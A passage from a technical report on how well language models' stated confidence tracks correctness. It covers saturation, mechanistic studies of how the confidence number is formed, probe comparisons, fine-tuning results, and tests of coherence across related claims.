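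The best measure can also depend on the length of the answer. Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, tested twelve open models that answer questions about images. One of their token measures takes the point in the answer where the model's next-token distribution is most spread out. Kernel language entropy, a graded form of sampled agreement, uses ten answers and measures how far they imply one another. The AUROCs were:

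| Measure | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Token spread | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Seifi and colleagues conclude that verbalised methods are best for sentence-length answers, but they count P(True) as verbalised. This report does not, because P(True) relies on token probabilities. The stated number never had the best AUROC. P(True) improved with model size, from an average of 0.66 for 2-billion-parameter models to 0.75 for the largest, but the stated number was still unreliable in larger models.

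A stated number can still add information to other measures. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) combines it with a score based on the geometry of repeated reasoning attempts. Adding the stated number raised the AUROC by 0.112 for a Claude model on MMLU-Pro, but by only 0.006 for Claude on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. For a Gemini model on medical questions, the stated number had an AUROC of 0.751 by itself but added almost nothing to the geometry score.

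### Saturation

Much of the poor discrimination comes from saturation. In Seifi and colleagues' tests, 80.7% of the predictions with a readable confidence had the maximum value, whether or not the answer was right. A program could not read a confidence from 9.6% of the replies.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, found even stronger saturation in text models. He gave 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, along with a short instruction to state a confidence from 0 to 100, and always took the most probable next token. On average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more on 91.7% of the questions. Two never went below 50%.

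The AUROCs were still slightly better than chance, ranging from 0.527 to 0.683. For example, suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, gives 50% to three of its wrong answers and gives 100% to everything else. Its AUROC is 0.55, but someone who checks only the low-confidence answers will find three of the 30 errors. Recalibration can lower every 100% to a more realistic value, but it cannot separate the 27 undetected errors from the 70 right answers. Cacioli therefore argues that researchers should check whether a confidence signal varies enough to be usable before measuring its calibration.

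He also tried a list of ten phrases, which nearly eliminated saturation in most of the models but cut accuracy to below 5% in five of the seven. As printed, the instruction is only to classify confidence in "the answer above", not to answer the question. This may explain the low accuracy, and it makes the result weak evidence about phrases in general.

Claude Opus 4.6 avoided saturation in ConfidenceBench, using the whole scale and generally being more accurate when it stated higher confidence. Cacioli tested small models with only brief prompts, and a more detailed prompt might produce more varied numbers from them. Where saturation remains, it can also hide incoherence between levels of abstraction.

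One likely cause of high stated confidence is the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, report average stated confidences of about 88% for the assistant versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 19% to 67% for the base versions across their experiments. Training on human preferences may reward a confident tone, and *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites evidence that reinforcement learning can make calibration worse. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, note that training and evaluation also reward a model for always giving an answer.

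### How the number is produced

A model might work out its confidence only when the user asks for it, or it might assess the answer earlier and retrieve that assessment when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested these two possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, mainly using trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open model.

A model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which pass through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed there. A mechanism called attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the main experiment, the prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for the model's confidence, ending in a colon. The activation at the line break cannot depend on the request, because the request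 comes later. If changing that activation systematically changes the stated confidence, the model must have formed some assessment before it reached the request.

The researchers first used steering, which adds a chosen direction to an activation. They took the difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions and added it at one token. At the line break, this raised or lowered the stated confidence, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the final colon, it worked best in layers 30–35, so the line break affected the stated confidence earlier in processing than the colon did. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break, which served as a control, or at the last token before the answer began.

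The researchers used patching to test whether the line break holds enough information to restore the model's stated confidence after it has been disrupted. They replaced the activations of the answer tokens with averages, so that the model could no longer assess the answer, and the stated confidence fell to the lowest class. They then put back one original activation at a time. Restoring the line break brought back part of the confidence, most strongly at layer 25. Restoring the colon brought back nearly all of it, but only in later layers, and restoring the control token had no effect.

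Two further interventions tested whether the model uses that activation and whether the activation represents confidence. Replacing the activation at the line break with an average partly disrupted the stated confidence, so the model does use it. In the second intervention, a high-confidence question got a lower rating when it received the line-break activation from a low-confidence question, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence did not produce these shifts. The activation therefore carries information about confidence that still affects the rating when the question and answer are different.

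The researchers traced the path between these points by blocking attention between tokens in a short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking the control token did. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed 21%, with the peak in layers 30–36. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, with the peak in layers 22–28.

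Together, the results suggest that the model assesses the answer as it finishes reading or writing it, stores the assessment just after the answer, and retrieves it when asked. The stored assessment also contains information beyond token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activation at the line break explained 38%.

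This may not be the only route. Patching restored only part of the confidence, and blocking left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the more than one hundred tokens in between could carry the information. Kumaran and colleagues call stored retrieval the dominant route in the settings they studied. They found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and on two other question sets. In the reasoning model Magistral Small, patching and swapping gave similar results, but averaging out the line break had little effect, apparently because the reasoning text held the same information.

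### When the number and internal signals of correctness diverge

A stored assessment can determine the confidence a model states without accurately predicting whether the answer is right. Several studies compare stated confidence with the predictions of a probe, a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's activations to predict something about its answers.

Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. Both probes worked on Qwen2.5-7B, but they relied on nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. The cosine similarity between the directions stayed below 0.04, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. The two predictions could still be correlated, because activations can vary along both directions together. As further evidence that they differ, calibration error fell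 by a factor of four to seven when the researchers used the model's internal accuracy estimate to steer its stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar also compared the directions for high confidence and high accuracy under two prompts. When the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the similarity between the directions rose to 0.26. When it solved the problem and rated itself in the same reply, the similarity fell as low as −0.63, an effect they call reasoning contamination. This is another reason to ask for confidence separately, though the result comes from a small base model and may not apply to current assistants.

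Other studies find internal signals that the stated number does not fully reflect. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the stated confidences of two reasoning models. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes probes that detect when a calculation uses corrupted input, while the stated confidence mainly reflects whether the final output looks plausible.

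A model's stated confidence can be poorly calibrated and still rank its forecasts as well as a probe does. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the stated probabilities of a small forecasting model had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.756 for a probe, but their ECE was 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. Since the rankings were about equally good, rescaling the stated probabilities might have achieved much of the probe's improvement in calibration.

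The two sets of findings can both be true. Kumaran and colleagues identify what drives the stated number, while the probe studies show that a model's activations also contain information about correctness that is missing from that number or reflected in it on the wrong scale. For example, Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The experiments also measure different things. Miao and Ungar's separate rating comes before any answer exists, so there is no assessment of an answer to retrieve.

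A successful probe is not enough to conclude that a model "knows" it is wrong and fails to say so, because the model may not use the information that the probe extracts. Researchers fit probes using questions with known answers, and the model does not have those answers when it states a confidence. Kumaran and colleagues also found places where a probe could extract information about correctness but changing the activation had no effect on the stated confidence.

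### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can make stated confidence much more accurate. In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence after a single answer. For each question, they sampled several answers, measured how often these agreed, and used the accuracy that usually went with that level of agreement as the confidence the model should state.

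For GPT-4.1 mini, ECE on new arithmetic questions fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Accuracy barely changed, so the improvement came from the stated confidences. After the model was trained on three subjects together, its ECE also fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and from 0.33 to 0.20 on legal questions. On questions about common misconceptions, AUROC improved but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

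The training did not reliably carry over to a closely related task, choosing which of two questions the model was more likely to answer correctly. Among pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the model's choices improved significantly on only one of three new subjects. Training on comparisons did not improve discrimination in single stated confidences either. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1 mini's results on both, but improved Llama's only on single confidences. If one internal estimate controlled both tasks, training on either should have helped the other.

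The choice of training examples also matters. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* first trained a small Gemma model on questions filtered by whether the model's most common answer was right. This planned experiment failed, apparently because the filter had removed the examples of low confidence. Training on all the questions produced confidences that could distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but the model stated only 5% or 95%, and its accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 points.

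Yax and colleagues trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. Before training, the models' verbalised confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on new topics, but Yax and colleagues read this confidence from a probe instead of asking the models to state it. The improvement therefore reflects both the training and the change in measurement.

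For each question, they compared this trained confidence with two quantities. One was accuracy, meaning the probability the model gave to the correct option. The other was output consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, whatever the correct option:

consistency = 1 − entropy of the option probabilities ÷ log(number of options).

A model that gives 0.97 to one of four options and 0.01 to each of the others has a consistency of about 0.88. If the favoured option is wrong, the model's accuracy on that question is 0.01.

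On arithmetic, where the test questions were very similar to the training questions, trained confidence followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, its correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from the training data, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The confidence of models trained on arithmetic also shifted to following consistency on science and medical questions. Across individual questions, the shift was larger for those further from the training data.

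A model can learn how often it is right on familiar kinds of question, much as an outside observer could from its past results. On unfamiliar questions, it has to rely on how strongly it favours one answer. This is often a useful signal, but it cannot reveal errors the model makes consistently.

### Questions at a new level

Neither Steyvers and colleagues nor Yax and colleagues varied the level of abstraction, so it is still unknown how training on one level affects another. Their results suggest two ways such training could go wrong.

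A model that has learned to state accurate confidences for days of birth may state too low a confidence when a user asks for the year. It can get many more years right than days, but if the year question is similar enough to the training questions, the model may carry over what it learned about days.

If the year question instead counts as unfamiliar, the confidence may follow output consistency. It would then often rightly be higher for the year than for the day, since answers that disagree on the day can agree on the year. But if the model confuses two people with the same name, it may choose the wrong year just as consistently as the wrong day. Its confidence would then rise for the year without any increase in accuracy.

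Steyvers and colleagues' comparison results raise a further concern. Training a model to state single confidences well may not teach it to compare answers, such as judging whether a day or a year is more likely to be right. Anyone who trains a model at one level should therefore test it on questions with known answers at every level they plan to use, and should include several levels in the training where possible. For longer answers, one way to do this is to train on confidences for individual claims.

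## Checking whether confidences at different levels agree

Checking whether a model's confidences at different levels agree requires only claims with clear logical links and the model's confidence in each. The check needs no answer key, so it also works on forecasts before their outcomes are known.

### The test step by step

1. Write linked claims. For a ladder, start from the most detailed claim and remove one detail at a time. For a question in steps, write a claim for each step and one that joins them. Add a negation and a few rival answers, because they expose faults that a ladder misses.
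2. Verify each link. Try to describe a situation in which the specific claim is true and the general one is false. If there is one, reword the pair or drop it.
3. Collect about five separate ratings of each claim, as in the default procedure.
4. Average the ratings of each claim, then sort the pairs into those in the right order, those that tie and those in reverse order.
5. Measure the size of each reversal, and how far each sum is from the total it should have.
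6. Estimate how many violations random variation would produce by itself, and compare that with the number found.

Links between claims are easy to get wrong. "Immanuel Kant was born in Königsberg" does not imply "Immanuel Kant was born in Russia", because the city, now Kaliningrad in Russia, was Prussian at the time. A model that is sure of the city and doubts the country has therefore not contradicted itself.

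Ties should be counted separately, because a test with a high share of them has had little chance of detecting a violation of monotonicity. Equal confidences don't violate it, and they often come from rounding. If a model would give 0.84 to the day and 0.86 to the year but answers in multiples of 0.05, it states 0.85 for both. Rounding alone can't reverse the order of two confidences.

To compare a reversal with a failed sum, it helps to have one scale for both. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, find the coherent set of probabilities nearest to the stated ones and report the largest change that any single number needs:

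incoherence = smallest possible value of max |stated probability − coherent probability|.

Someone betting against the model could guarantee a profit per dollar staked equal to this distance. In one of the paper's examples, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to a stock's return falling in two neighbouring ranges, and 0.8167 to its falling in either. The first two add up to 0.7833, so the third is 0.0334 too high. Sharing the correction equally among the three numbers changes each by 0.0111, which is the distance. If a model gives a confidence of 0.88 in the day of an event and 0.82 in the year, the distance is 0.03, because both can move to 0.85. If its confidences in a claim and its negation total 1.10, the distance is 0.05.

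Under this measure, rounding to whole percentages can produce an incoherence of at most 0.005, because it moves each number by no more than that. Rounding to multiples of five percentage points can produce at most 0.025.

Random variation between replies is harder to rule out. Suppose five confidence ratings for the day average 0.84 and five for the year average 0.80, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The standard error of the difference is √(0.05²/5 + 0.05²/5), or about 0.03, so a reversal of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

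*Beyond Calibration* estimates a noise floor for negation pairs across a whole test set, which is the violation that a coherent model with the same random variation would show. The researchers ask every question twice, take the difference between a pair's two totals and divide it by √2, because the difference between two noisy totals varies √2 times as much as one total. A pair that totals 1.05 the first time and 1.01 the second contributes 0.04 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.03.

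A similar check for ladders is to rate the same claim in two batches and count how often the first batch's confidence exceeds the second's by the margin that counts as a reversal. These reversals are all noise, because the claim is the same in both batches. At a temperature of 0 the replies barely vary, so paraphrasing the request is a better way to get repeated ratings.

### More specific and more general claims

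Freedman and Toni built the Rational Probabilistic Belief dataset to test monotonicity and negation. They asked GPT-4o for claims with a 10% to 90% chance of being true, using one prompt for historical claims, one for scientific claims and one that told it to pose as an expert. They removed near-duplicates from the resulting 800 claims, along with any to which nobody could reasonably assign a probability, which left 517. GPT-4o then wrote a negated, a more specific and a more general version of each. The researchers checked every version by hand and corrected the faulty ones.

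They also kept the versions close in probability. For example, one base claim says that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Adding that left-handed people are also more than twice as tall would give a valid specific version, but it would be useless as a test because almost any model would rate it near zero.

The claims have no settled truth value, so the ratings measure the probability a model assigns to a statement rather than its stated confidence in an answer it has given. Freedman and Toni used 117 base claims to choose among four prompts and the other 400 for the test, or only 100 for GPT-4o to save money. Each prompt contained one statement and asked for a confidence from 0% to 100%. They averaged five replies.

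The middle columns below show how often the confidences were in the right order, and the last column shows how often a claim and its negation missed a total of 100% by more than 15 points:

| Model | Specialisation | Generalisation | Negation off by over 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.595 | 0.725 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.590 | 0.748 | 0.675 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.548 | 0.738 | 0.700 |
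| Gemma 7B | 0.452 | 0.515 | 0.502 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.618 | 0.788 | 0.788 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.627 | 0.771 | 0.446 |
| GPT-4o | 0.660 | 0.740 | 0.460 |
| Average | 0.584 | 0.718 | 0.640 |

Ordering each pair at random would succeed half the time, so an average of 0.584 for specialisation is poor. Telling the models to think step by step barely helped, with averages of 0.576 for specialisation and 0.729 for generalisation. A more elaborate method, in which the model writes arguments for and against each claim, gave 0.582 and 0.726.

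Freedman and Toni's strict inequalities, however, count equal confidences as failures. The success rates do not separate these ties from reversals, so a score of 0.584, for example, does not mean that 41.6% of the pairs were in the wrong order. For the IQ claim, the general version adds only the possibility that the two groups have the same average. That may justify only a percentage point or two more confidence, which a model that answers in multiples of five can't express. The prompt also invited moderate probabilities when the model was unsure, which may have pushed different claims towards the same few numbers.

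One of the paper's experiments suggests that ties matter. It averaged the five most likely numbers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, weighted by token probability, instead of sampling replies. In the paper's example, a model gives 95 a probability of 0.80 and 90 a probability of 0.18. Five sampled replies will often all be 95, whereas the weighted average is 94 and shifts with any change in the probabilities. With this method, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 0.660 to 0.760 on specialisation and from 0.740 to 0.830 on generalisation. GPT-4o mini also improved, from 0.627 to 0.712 and from 0.771 to 0.825, although the paper's discussion describes no gain in monotonicity for it. One plausible reason for the improvements is that the weighted averages are finer and rarely tie. Because the method uses token probabilities, its results do not reflect verbalised confidence alone.

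Ties also seem to explain Gemma 7B's results. It had the lowest success rates on both kinds of pair, but it did better on negation than the other open models, and its average deviation on generalisation was smaller than that of the GPT models. A model that reports about 50% confidence in every claim would produce this pattern. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini failed less often, but their deviations were larger when they did.

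Specialisation and generalisation test the same rule, yet every model did worse on specialisation. One reason may be that the specific versions are closer to the base claims. Models may also find added detail convincing, as people do in the conjunction fallacy, where they judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. The dataset does not distinguish between these explanations.

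### A pull towards the middle

An earlier experiment suggests that some incoherence is systematic and that ladders would not reveal it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, half of them about the English weather. They combined the stated probabilities into sums that must equal zero, such as

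P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The size of the error depended on the balance of plus and minus terms. Sums with equal numbers of each tend to stay near zero, and those with more plus terms rise above it. Human judgements show the same pattern.

Zhu and Griffiths favour an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, in which each judgement mixes an underlying coherent probability with a prior centred on 0.5. On average,

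stated probability = (N × underlying probability + β) ÷ (N + 2β),

where N is the number of samples behind the judgement and β is the strength of the prior. With N = 8 and β = 1, the stated probability is 0.8 times the underlying one plus 0.1. Take underlying probabilities of 0.3 for A, 0.2 for "B and not A" and 0.5 for "A or B". The model states 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, and the second sum is 0.10 instead of zero.

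A model that follows the same formula would pass the ladder and negation tests and fail only when given three or more rival answers. It would pass the ladder test because a higher underlying probability always gives a higher stated one. It would pass the negation test because the stated probabilities of a claim and its negation still total 1 (0.8 × 1 + 2 × 0.1 = 1). But the stated probabilities of three rival answers that cover every possibility total 1.1, and those of four total 1.2.

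Repeated judgements in the experiment varied most near 0.5, so claims with mid-range confidence need more ratings. The larger models had smaller errors and varied less, but none was fully coherent.

### Negations and rival answers

A partition is a set of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as the options of a multiple-choice question, so confidences in them should total 100%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports this total for four options, averaged over models. It ranged from about 198% to 315%, depending on the confidence measure, when the options were presented as the model's own answers, and from about 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's. One of the three measures was P(True), which is not verbalised confidence. A pull towards 50% can't explain totals above 200%, because four options at 50% each add up to only 200%.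 For a coherence test, the safest choice is to put every claim in the user's message, so that claims at different levels are all presented as the user's.

*Beyond Calibration* tests negations and partitions on two very different systems. Jev, a closed model from the company TypeSafe, is a typed-decision model, which answers a yes/no or multiple-choice question with a probability instead of text. Qwen3.8-27B is an open language model released in August 2026, which the researchers ran without extended reasoning. They took 160 items with three possible labels each, from sets on logical inference and medical research. For each label they asked whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. They read Qwen's probabilities from its first token and, for the negation pairs only, also asked it to state them:

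| | Jev | Qwen, first token | Qwen, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance of negation pairs from a total of 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Negation pairs off by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Both answers "yes" or both "no", out of 480 pairs | 32 | 200 | 57 |
| Mean total for the three labels | 1.14 | 0.71 | not tested |
| Monotonicity broken by more than 0.05 | 8.4% | 14.5% | not tested |

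Qwen's verbalised confidences broke the negation rule less often than Jev's probabilities did, but by larger amounts. Of Qwen's 960 stated probabilities, 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. Giving 0.95 to a claim and 0.05 to its negation satisfies the rule exactly, while giving 0.95 to both misses it by 0.9. Scoring only by the share of violations would therefore favour the verbalised confidences, while scoring by their average size would favour Jev's probabilities.

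The monotonicity test used the fact that one label rules out the others. For example, if a hypothesis follows from a text, it does not contradict the text, so "the label is entailment" can't be more probable than "the label is not contradiction". The researchers did not collect verbalised confidences for the disjunctions or report this test for them, so the last two rows don't show how a model's stated numbers behave.

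This comparison can mislead if one system is more confident, because a model that often answers near 0 or 1 has less room to miss a total of 1. The researchers therefore repeated it on pairs where Jev and Qwen's first token gave the label similar probabilities. The gap remained, with incoherence of 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen's first token. Random variation does not account for Jev's incoherence, since its noise floor was 0.013.

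Jev's errors partly fit a pull towards 0.5. With three labels, coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for "one of the other two". Jev's were on average 0.047 too high for single labels and 0.043 too low for the pairs, as such a pull would produce. But the pull should also have lowered its probabilities for "not this label", which were almost exactly right on average. Jev's answers therefore seem to depend on how a question describes a possibility as well as on how probable the possibility is. The study did not control for paraphrase, so part of the incoherence may be sensitivity to wording.

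### Questions in two steps

Matta and colleagues applied the test to decomposition using a set of measures they call C1, which covers the probability rules, agreement between paraphrases, calibration and discrimination. They tested the product rule and monotonicity on two-step questions, like the one about the country of a book's author. These questions came from MuSiQue, a dataset built from Wikipedia facts. They asked the model the full question and then, separately, the second step with the correct author supplied.

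The monotonicity test checks whether the model is at least as confident in the second step as in the full question, because part of the work has already been done by then. The other test applies the product rule to the model's confidences in the full question and its two steps.

The main model was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model. It answered each question 16 times, and the researchers measured confidence in three ways: a number the model stated in a follow-up, a P(True)-style token probability, and agreement among the 16 answers. For each measure, a question's confidence was that of its highest-scoring answer.

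| | Verbalised | Token probability | Sampled agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Monotonicity violations | 4.9% | not stated | 31.0% |
| Mean distance of rival answers from a total of 1 | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |

When confidence was measured by sampled agreement, models violated monotonicity in 31.0% of cases, meaning they were less confident on easier questions. The paper's abstract reports this rate without naming the measure, so readers can easily mistake it for a finding about verbalised confidence. Verbalised confidence violated monotonicity in 4.9% of cases, a low rate that Matta and colleagues attribute to saturation rather than to coherence.

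The last row, measured on short factual questions, supports them. When the 16 attempts at a question produced several different answers, the model still gave each one high confidence. An average distance of about 5 means the confidences in these answers added up to roughly 6 on average. Sampled agreement scores zero only because shares of the same 16 answers must add up to 1.

The appendix has monotonicity results for five further models:

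| Model | Monotonicity violations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.3% | 9.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.0% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2% | 7.2 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22.5% | 6.6 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.7% | 6.9 points |

These figures also appear to be for sampled agreement. The standard errors imply only about 14 pairs for the smallest model and 35 to 40 for each of the others, so the ranking is uncertain. The average distance from the product rule ranged from 0.244 to 0.320 across the five models. Asking Llama 3 8B to think step by step reduced its distance from 0.244 to 0.144. Freedman and Toni saw a smaller improvement from the same phrase, but they used a different measure of confidence and tested a different rule.

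### When a reversal is not a contradiction

A model with coherent beliefs can fail the two-step test. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Alistair MacLean wrote a certain book, and certain that MacLean was born in Scotland. Asked where the book's author was born, it answers "Scotland" with a confidence of 0.9. The real author is an obscure novelist. The tester now names him and asks where he was born. The model knows little about him and gives its best guess a confidence of 0.4. Its confidence is lower on the supposedly easier question because the two answers are about different people.

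Matta and colleagues count the full question as right only if both steps are right. When a model is asked only for a country, its stated confidence is instead an estimate of how likely the country is to be right, however the model reached it.

Shortcuts make the product test unreliable for the same reason. If a model remembers that a book is by a Scottish writer but not which one, its confidence in the writer's country can be far above the product and still be coherent.

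Supplying the first answer also changes the prompt. Andrews and Sarkar found that details irrelevant to a forecast could increase incoherence tenfold, so a drop in confidence may come from the added text rather than the fact it states. One useful control is to supply the model's own first answer instead of the correct one. If its confidence still falls, an unfamiliar author is not the cause. Another is to add an irrelevant sentence of similar length to the full question.

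Sampling noise also affects the estimated shares. With 16 answers, a true share of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125. If the true shares for the two questions were equal, chance would put nearly half of the untied pairs in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not responsible, since inconsistency grew when they went from 4 to 16 answers, but they measured that growth between paraphrases of a question, not between a question and its second step. Their appendix also describes the pairs as the full question and its first step, whereas the main text uses the second. The 31.0% rate is best read as an upper limit on incoherence for this model and these questions.

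Fixed claims avoid most of these problems. A tester can ask separately about three statements:

- The author of this book is Alistair MacLean.
- The author of this book was born in Scotland.
- The author of this book is Alistair MacLean, and he was born in Scotland.

A model's confidence in the third statement can't coherently exceed its confidence in either of the others, however it arrives at those confidences. To check the product rule, the tester also asks, "If the author of this book is Alistair MacLean, how likely is it that the author was born in Scotland?" The model's confidence in the first statement multiplied by its answer should equal its confidence in the third.

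### Saturation as false coherence

Matta and colleagues count ties as passes, whereas Freedman and Toni count them as failures. A saturated model therefore looks coherent in the first study and incoherent in the second, so the 4.9% and 41.6% failure rates are not comparable. Choosing the highest of 16 confidences makes saturation worse, because if a model's ratings of a question range from 0.85 to 1.0, the highest will usually be at or near 1.0 at both levels.

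The violation rate can be low even when the confidences have no real order. If 90% of pairs tie at 1.0 and 4.9% are reversed, nearly half of the untied pairs are in the wrong order, about what would be expected by chance. The share of reversals among untied pairs should therefore appear next to the overall rate.

Different tests also catch different kinds of empty answer. The table shows four ways of answering without considering the facts of a question:

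| Stated confidence | Ladder, ties pass | Ladder, ties fail | Negation | Three rival answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for everything | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| 0.5 for everything | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| 0.6 for any day, 0.8 for any year, and the remainder for their negations | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| 0.3 for any day, 0.8 for any year, and the remainder for their negations | passes | passes | passes | passes for days, fails for years |

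No set of logical tests is enough by itself. *Beyond Calibration* points out that a system could pass all of the paper's checks by giving 1/3 to each individual label and 2/3 to its complement, without conveying anything about any item. A tester also needs some questions with known answers to see whether the confidences distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Large, recent models can also state near-constant confidence. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six language models judged the ages of the people who had written certain answers. DeepSeek V4 stated an average confidence of 88.0 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 5.2. Claude Fable 5 averaged 67.7 with a standard deviation of 7.0, and the correlation between its confidence and being right was 0.12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, that correlation was negative. The task is unusual and may give models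 little to go on, but confidences this uniform would also tie, or nearly tie, on many ladders.

### Differences between models and prompts in 2026

Andrews and Sarkar provide the broadest recent test of stated probabilities. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. They combined four basic ranges to produce 14 claims, including ladders, negations and partitions. They asked each question in a separate session, and the models answered to four decimal places, so rounding could cause at most 0.00005 of incoherence.

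GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025, had the lowest average incoherence, at 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, at 0.199. The researchers had chosen GPT-OSS-120B for most of their experiments because it looked unusually coherent in early trials. Accuracy differed far less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, though coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

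The results varied with the prompt even for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding the number of past returns in each range made its forecasts more coherent. Telling it to count those returns and then adjust the proportions by judgement made the forecasts much less coherent, as did adding a news headline about the company. A user who gives the model more information at one level than at another may therefore create the contradiction that the test finds.

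Incoherence also rose when claims had more logical links. The researchers showed GPT-OSS-120B two stocks at once and asked about each separately, then added claims that joined them, such as both returns falling in certain ranges. The joint claims raised average incoherence by 0.0024, which is more than the model's average on single stocks. Part of any such increase is automatic, because adding claims can never lower this measure. But incoherence was also higher for more closely linked claims when the number of claims stayed the same. Researchers comparing models should therefore test them on the same set of claims, and a good result on two-level ladders may not carry over to longer ones.

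Some newer models may do much better on simple links between claims. *Beyond Calibration* cites a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5's confidences followed the negation rule almost perfectly. Zhu and Griffiths' formula shows that this result does not establish that its confidences would also be consistent across three or more rival claims.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) designed a test using forecasting questions from June 2026. It covers several logical links between questions and compares answers given in separate chats with answers given in a single shared one. For example, a film that scores at least 95% on a review site must also score at least 90%, so a model's probability for the first shouldn't exceed its probability for the second. More broadly, they found that models generally broke the rules of probability when updating on new evidence unaided,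 but improved drastically with reasoning and the ability to run code. These tools might help less with coherence across separate chats, where the model has no access to its other answers.

Probabilities taken from inside a model can also be close to coherent. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to read 12 models' probabilities for single statements and for statements of the form "Given x, P". The probabilities were rarely exactly coherent, but the median adjustment needed to make them so was small, from 0.015 to 0.062 across three subjects. The probes were trained and calibrated on statements with known labels, so some of this coherence may come from the probes. The result is not evidence that the models would state coherent confidences if asked.

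### Single answers and the overall score

Confidence in single answers also has an exact link to a model's estimate of its score on a whole test. The expected number of right answers is the sum of the confidences:

expected score = P(answer 1 is right) + P(answer 2 is right) + … + P(answer n is right).

The expected number of correct answers is the sum of the model's confidences in each answer, even if its errors tend to occur together. If a model answers 100 questions with an average confidence of 0.85, that sum is 85. If it predicts 70 correct answers in a new conversation, the two levels disagree by 15 answers, and the tester can see this before marking any of them.

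The tester shows the model all the questions and its answers, without the individual confidences, and asks how many answers it expects to be right. The request is worth repeating with the questions in a different order, since a long list may affect the estimate. The tester can then use the answer key to see which level was closer. Freedman and Toni, Matta and colleagues, and Andrews and Sarkar compare only individual claims or questions, so their results do not indicate whether a model that overrates single answers also overrates its total.

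## Correcting confidences that contradict one another

If a set of confidences fails a coherence check, at least one of them is wrong, but the check does not show which one. A program can still replace them with a coherent set. Some corrections use only the stated numbers, while others require asking the model more questions or having access to its activations.

### Averaging and least squares

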